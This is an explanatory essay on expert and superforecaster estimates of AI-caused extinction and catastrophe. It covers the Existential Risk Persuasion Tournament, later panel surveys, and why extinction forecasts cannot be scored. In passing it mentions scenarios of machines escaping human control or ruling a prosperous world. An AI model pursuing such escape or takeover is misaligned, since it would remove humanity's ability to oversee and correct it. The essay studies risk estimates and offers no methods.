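The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was an attempt to get more careful estimates. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes how 169 forecasters made predictions and tried to persuade one another over several stages. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war or disease. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions.

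The organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. A forecast of extinction would therefore come true even if 4,000 people survived. It would not come true if machines took control and kept eight billion people alive in comfort, so the tournament's figures leave out the disempowerment that the AI Impacts figures include.

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
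|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction: fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for extinction is eight times the superforecasters', but both groups think extinction is roughly a fifth to a quarter as likely as catastrophe. They seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The experts' 3 per cent is imprecise because it comes from about 30 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 10 per cent.

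Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate to find out why. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

An existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. Nobody could confirm such a collapse for a very long time. The definition excludes a prosperous world under permanent AI rule, which many people worried about AI would count as doom.

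Neither group changed its views much this time either. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reports that they disagreed mainly about the long-term future and about which side has the burden of proof. A sceptic may want strong evidence that AI is different from earlier technologies, since none of them has wiped out humanity. A worried person may reason that people dominate other animals by being cleverer, and so want strong evidence that cleverer machines would be safe.

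Bayes' rule shows why discussion didn't resolve the disagreement. To move from 0.12 per cent to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't. Few facts about today's AI systems are nearly that decisive, so two reasonable people can read the same evidence and still give very different probabilities.

### The figures from 2025 and 2026

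The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports panellists' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the probability that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. They gave estimates for two scenarios for 2030: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

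| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This survey comes closer than the others to estimating the danger under a stated condition. But the condition is that AI reaches a certain level of ability by 2030, which could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. The outcome also isn't extinction, since a disaster that killed 10 per cent of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

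"Catastrophe" can mean far less than that. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, which could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The panel's 1 per cent for the same year was for a more severe outcome, so the two figures don't show that MIT's experts are ten times as worried.

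The largest recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), did not ask for probabilities. It collected 4,260 responses in the summer of 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk, well behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a correction to the emphasis on extinction, and it probably is one for researchers' priorities. It doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about something nearly certain, such as fake news.

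None of these extinction or catastrophe questions uses the word "Singularity". Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided it in an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, because it would have associated their questionnaire with particular groups and opinions. They asked instead about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical human, and respondents gave a mean probability of 18 per cent to an existential catastrophe if such machines exist. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of panel questions that the Forecasting Research Institute designed around the idea that AI research might set off an explosion of capabilities, but those questions covered research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure.

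Anyone who quotes a survey as the probability that "the Singularity will wipe us out" has therefore added the Singularity themselves.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies slow feedback and the lack of good stand-ins for distant outcomes as obstacles to learning this way about extinction.

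A common scoring rule squares the forecaster's error, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 10 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, and under this rule people do best on average by stating what they really believe. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to record the 0.81. Every recorded score will come from a world in which humanity survived, so a forecast of zero will always score best.

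Bets fail for the same reason, unless the worried side gets its money first. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried researcher $100 now, and the researcher repays the sceptic in ten years if humanity survives. A researcher who puts extinction at 10 per cent should be willing to repay $111, since 90 per cent of $111 is about $100. That adds only about 1 per cent a year in extra interest, a difference that ordinary interest rates and the chance that the researcher won't pay would hide. Such a bet might reveal what people believe, but its result still couldn't show who was right about the probability.

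One substitute is to forecast events that would come earlier. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3 per cent annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and 1.5 per cent if AI models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The researchers then ran that test and found that models had already passed it, which the median respondent hadn't expected until after 2030. People could check part of the forecast within months, and anyone who trusts the experts' estimates now has a reason to use the higher one.

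Many forecasters have done badly on checks like this. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters gave only a 9.7 per cent chance to AI benchmark results that happened. In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came after three. These errors weaken the case for using either group's expertise as a reason to trust its low extinction figures. They don't show that those figures are too low, because faster progress makes extinction more likely only if the later steps of the argument hold.

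Accurate forecasts of progress have the same limitation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The group's median predictions for tests of AI research ability were mostly right, but predicting next year's test scores correctly doesn't show that someone is right about the risk of extinction.

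The other substitute is to ask people what other forecasters will say. The tournament's organisers paid participants partly for predicting other people's answers on the long-run questions, a method called reciprocal scoring. This lets the organisers pay out soon and gives participants a reason to consider the best arguments their colleagues will find. The participants who predicted others best tended to give lower risk estimates, while the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is evidence about who understood the group, but if the whole group is wrong about AI, reciprocal scoring rewards the people who share its mistake.

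Readers can mistake a forecast of other people's opinions for the probability of an event. The institute once asked its expert panel what share of panellists would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of events, and first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose a panellist is sure that progress will be rapid, but expects 28 per cent of colleagues to call it slow. The panellist should then answer 28 per cent for slow progress, despite thinking it impossible. The institute corrected its report after a reader complained, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

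### Are rough numbers better than none?

O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys shouldn't ask researchers for a probability of extinction at all. In their view, asking implies that researchers have privileged access to the future, and the resulting figure hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They would rather have policymakers work with researchers on harms that already concern the public.

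Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but replies that policy always depends on guesses about the future. A government that rushes or restricts a technology is guessing about its benefits and harms, whether or not it writes the guess down. The survey also disproved the reassuring claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Karger makes the related point in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a shared set of probabilities lets people say how far they disagree with it, and why.

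Grace and Karger have the better case when a decision would be the same across the whole range of estimates. At today's population, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3 per cent to about 240 million. Either figure could justify spending a lot on safety research, so a government needn't settle the dispute first. But a permanent ban on advanced AI would also mean giving up any cures and other benefits, so whether it is worthwhile could easily depend on whether the risk is nearer 0.38 or 20 per cent, which no survey can determine.

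Axios compares a p(doom) of 10 per cent with a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, which no passenger would accept. A fair objection is that airlines base their figures on millions of flights, while Hubinger's estimate comes from judgement. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A passenger who heard the equivalent from an airline's head of safety would have good reason not to fly, even if the 10 per cent was a guess.

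A government also can't decide what to do from a single figure. Controls on synthetic DNA would help if most of the 10 per cent comes from people using AI to make viruses, but they would do much less if most of it comes from machines that escape control. The biologists' estimates are more useful here because they include the effect of a policy. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimated annual risk of an epidemic fell from 1.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent.
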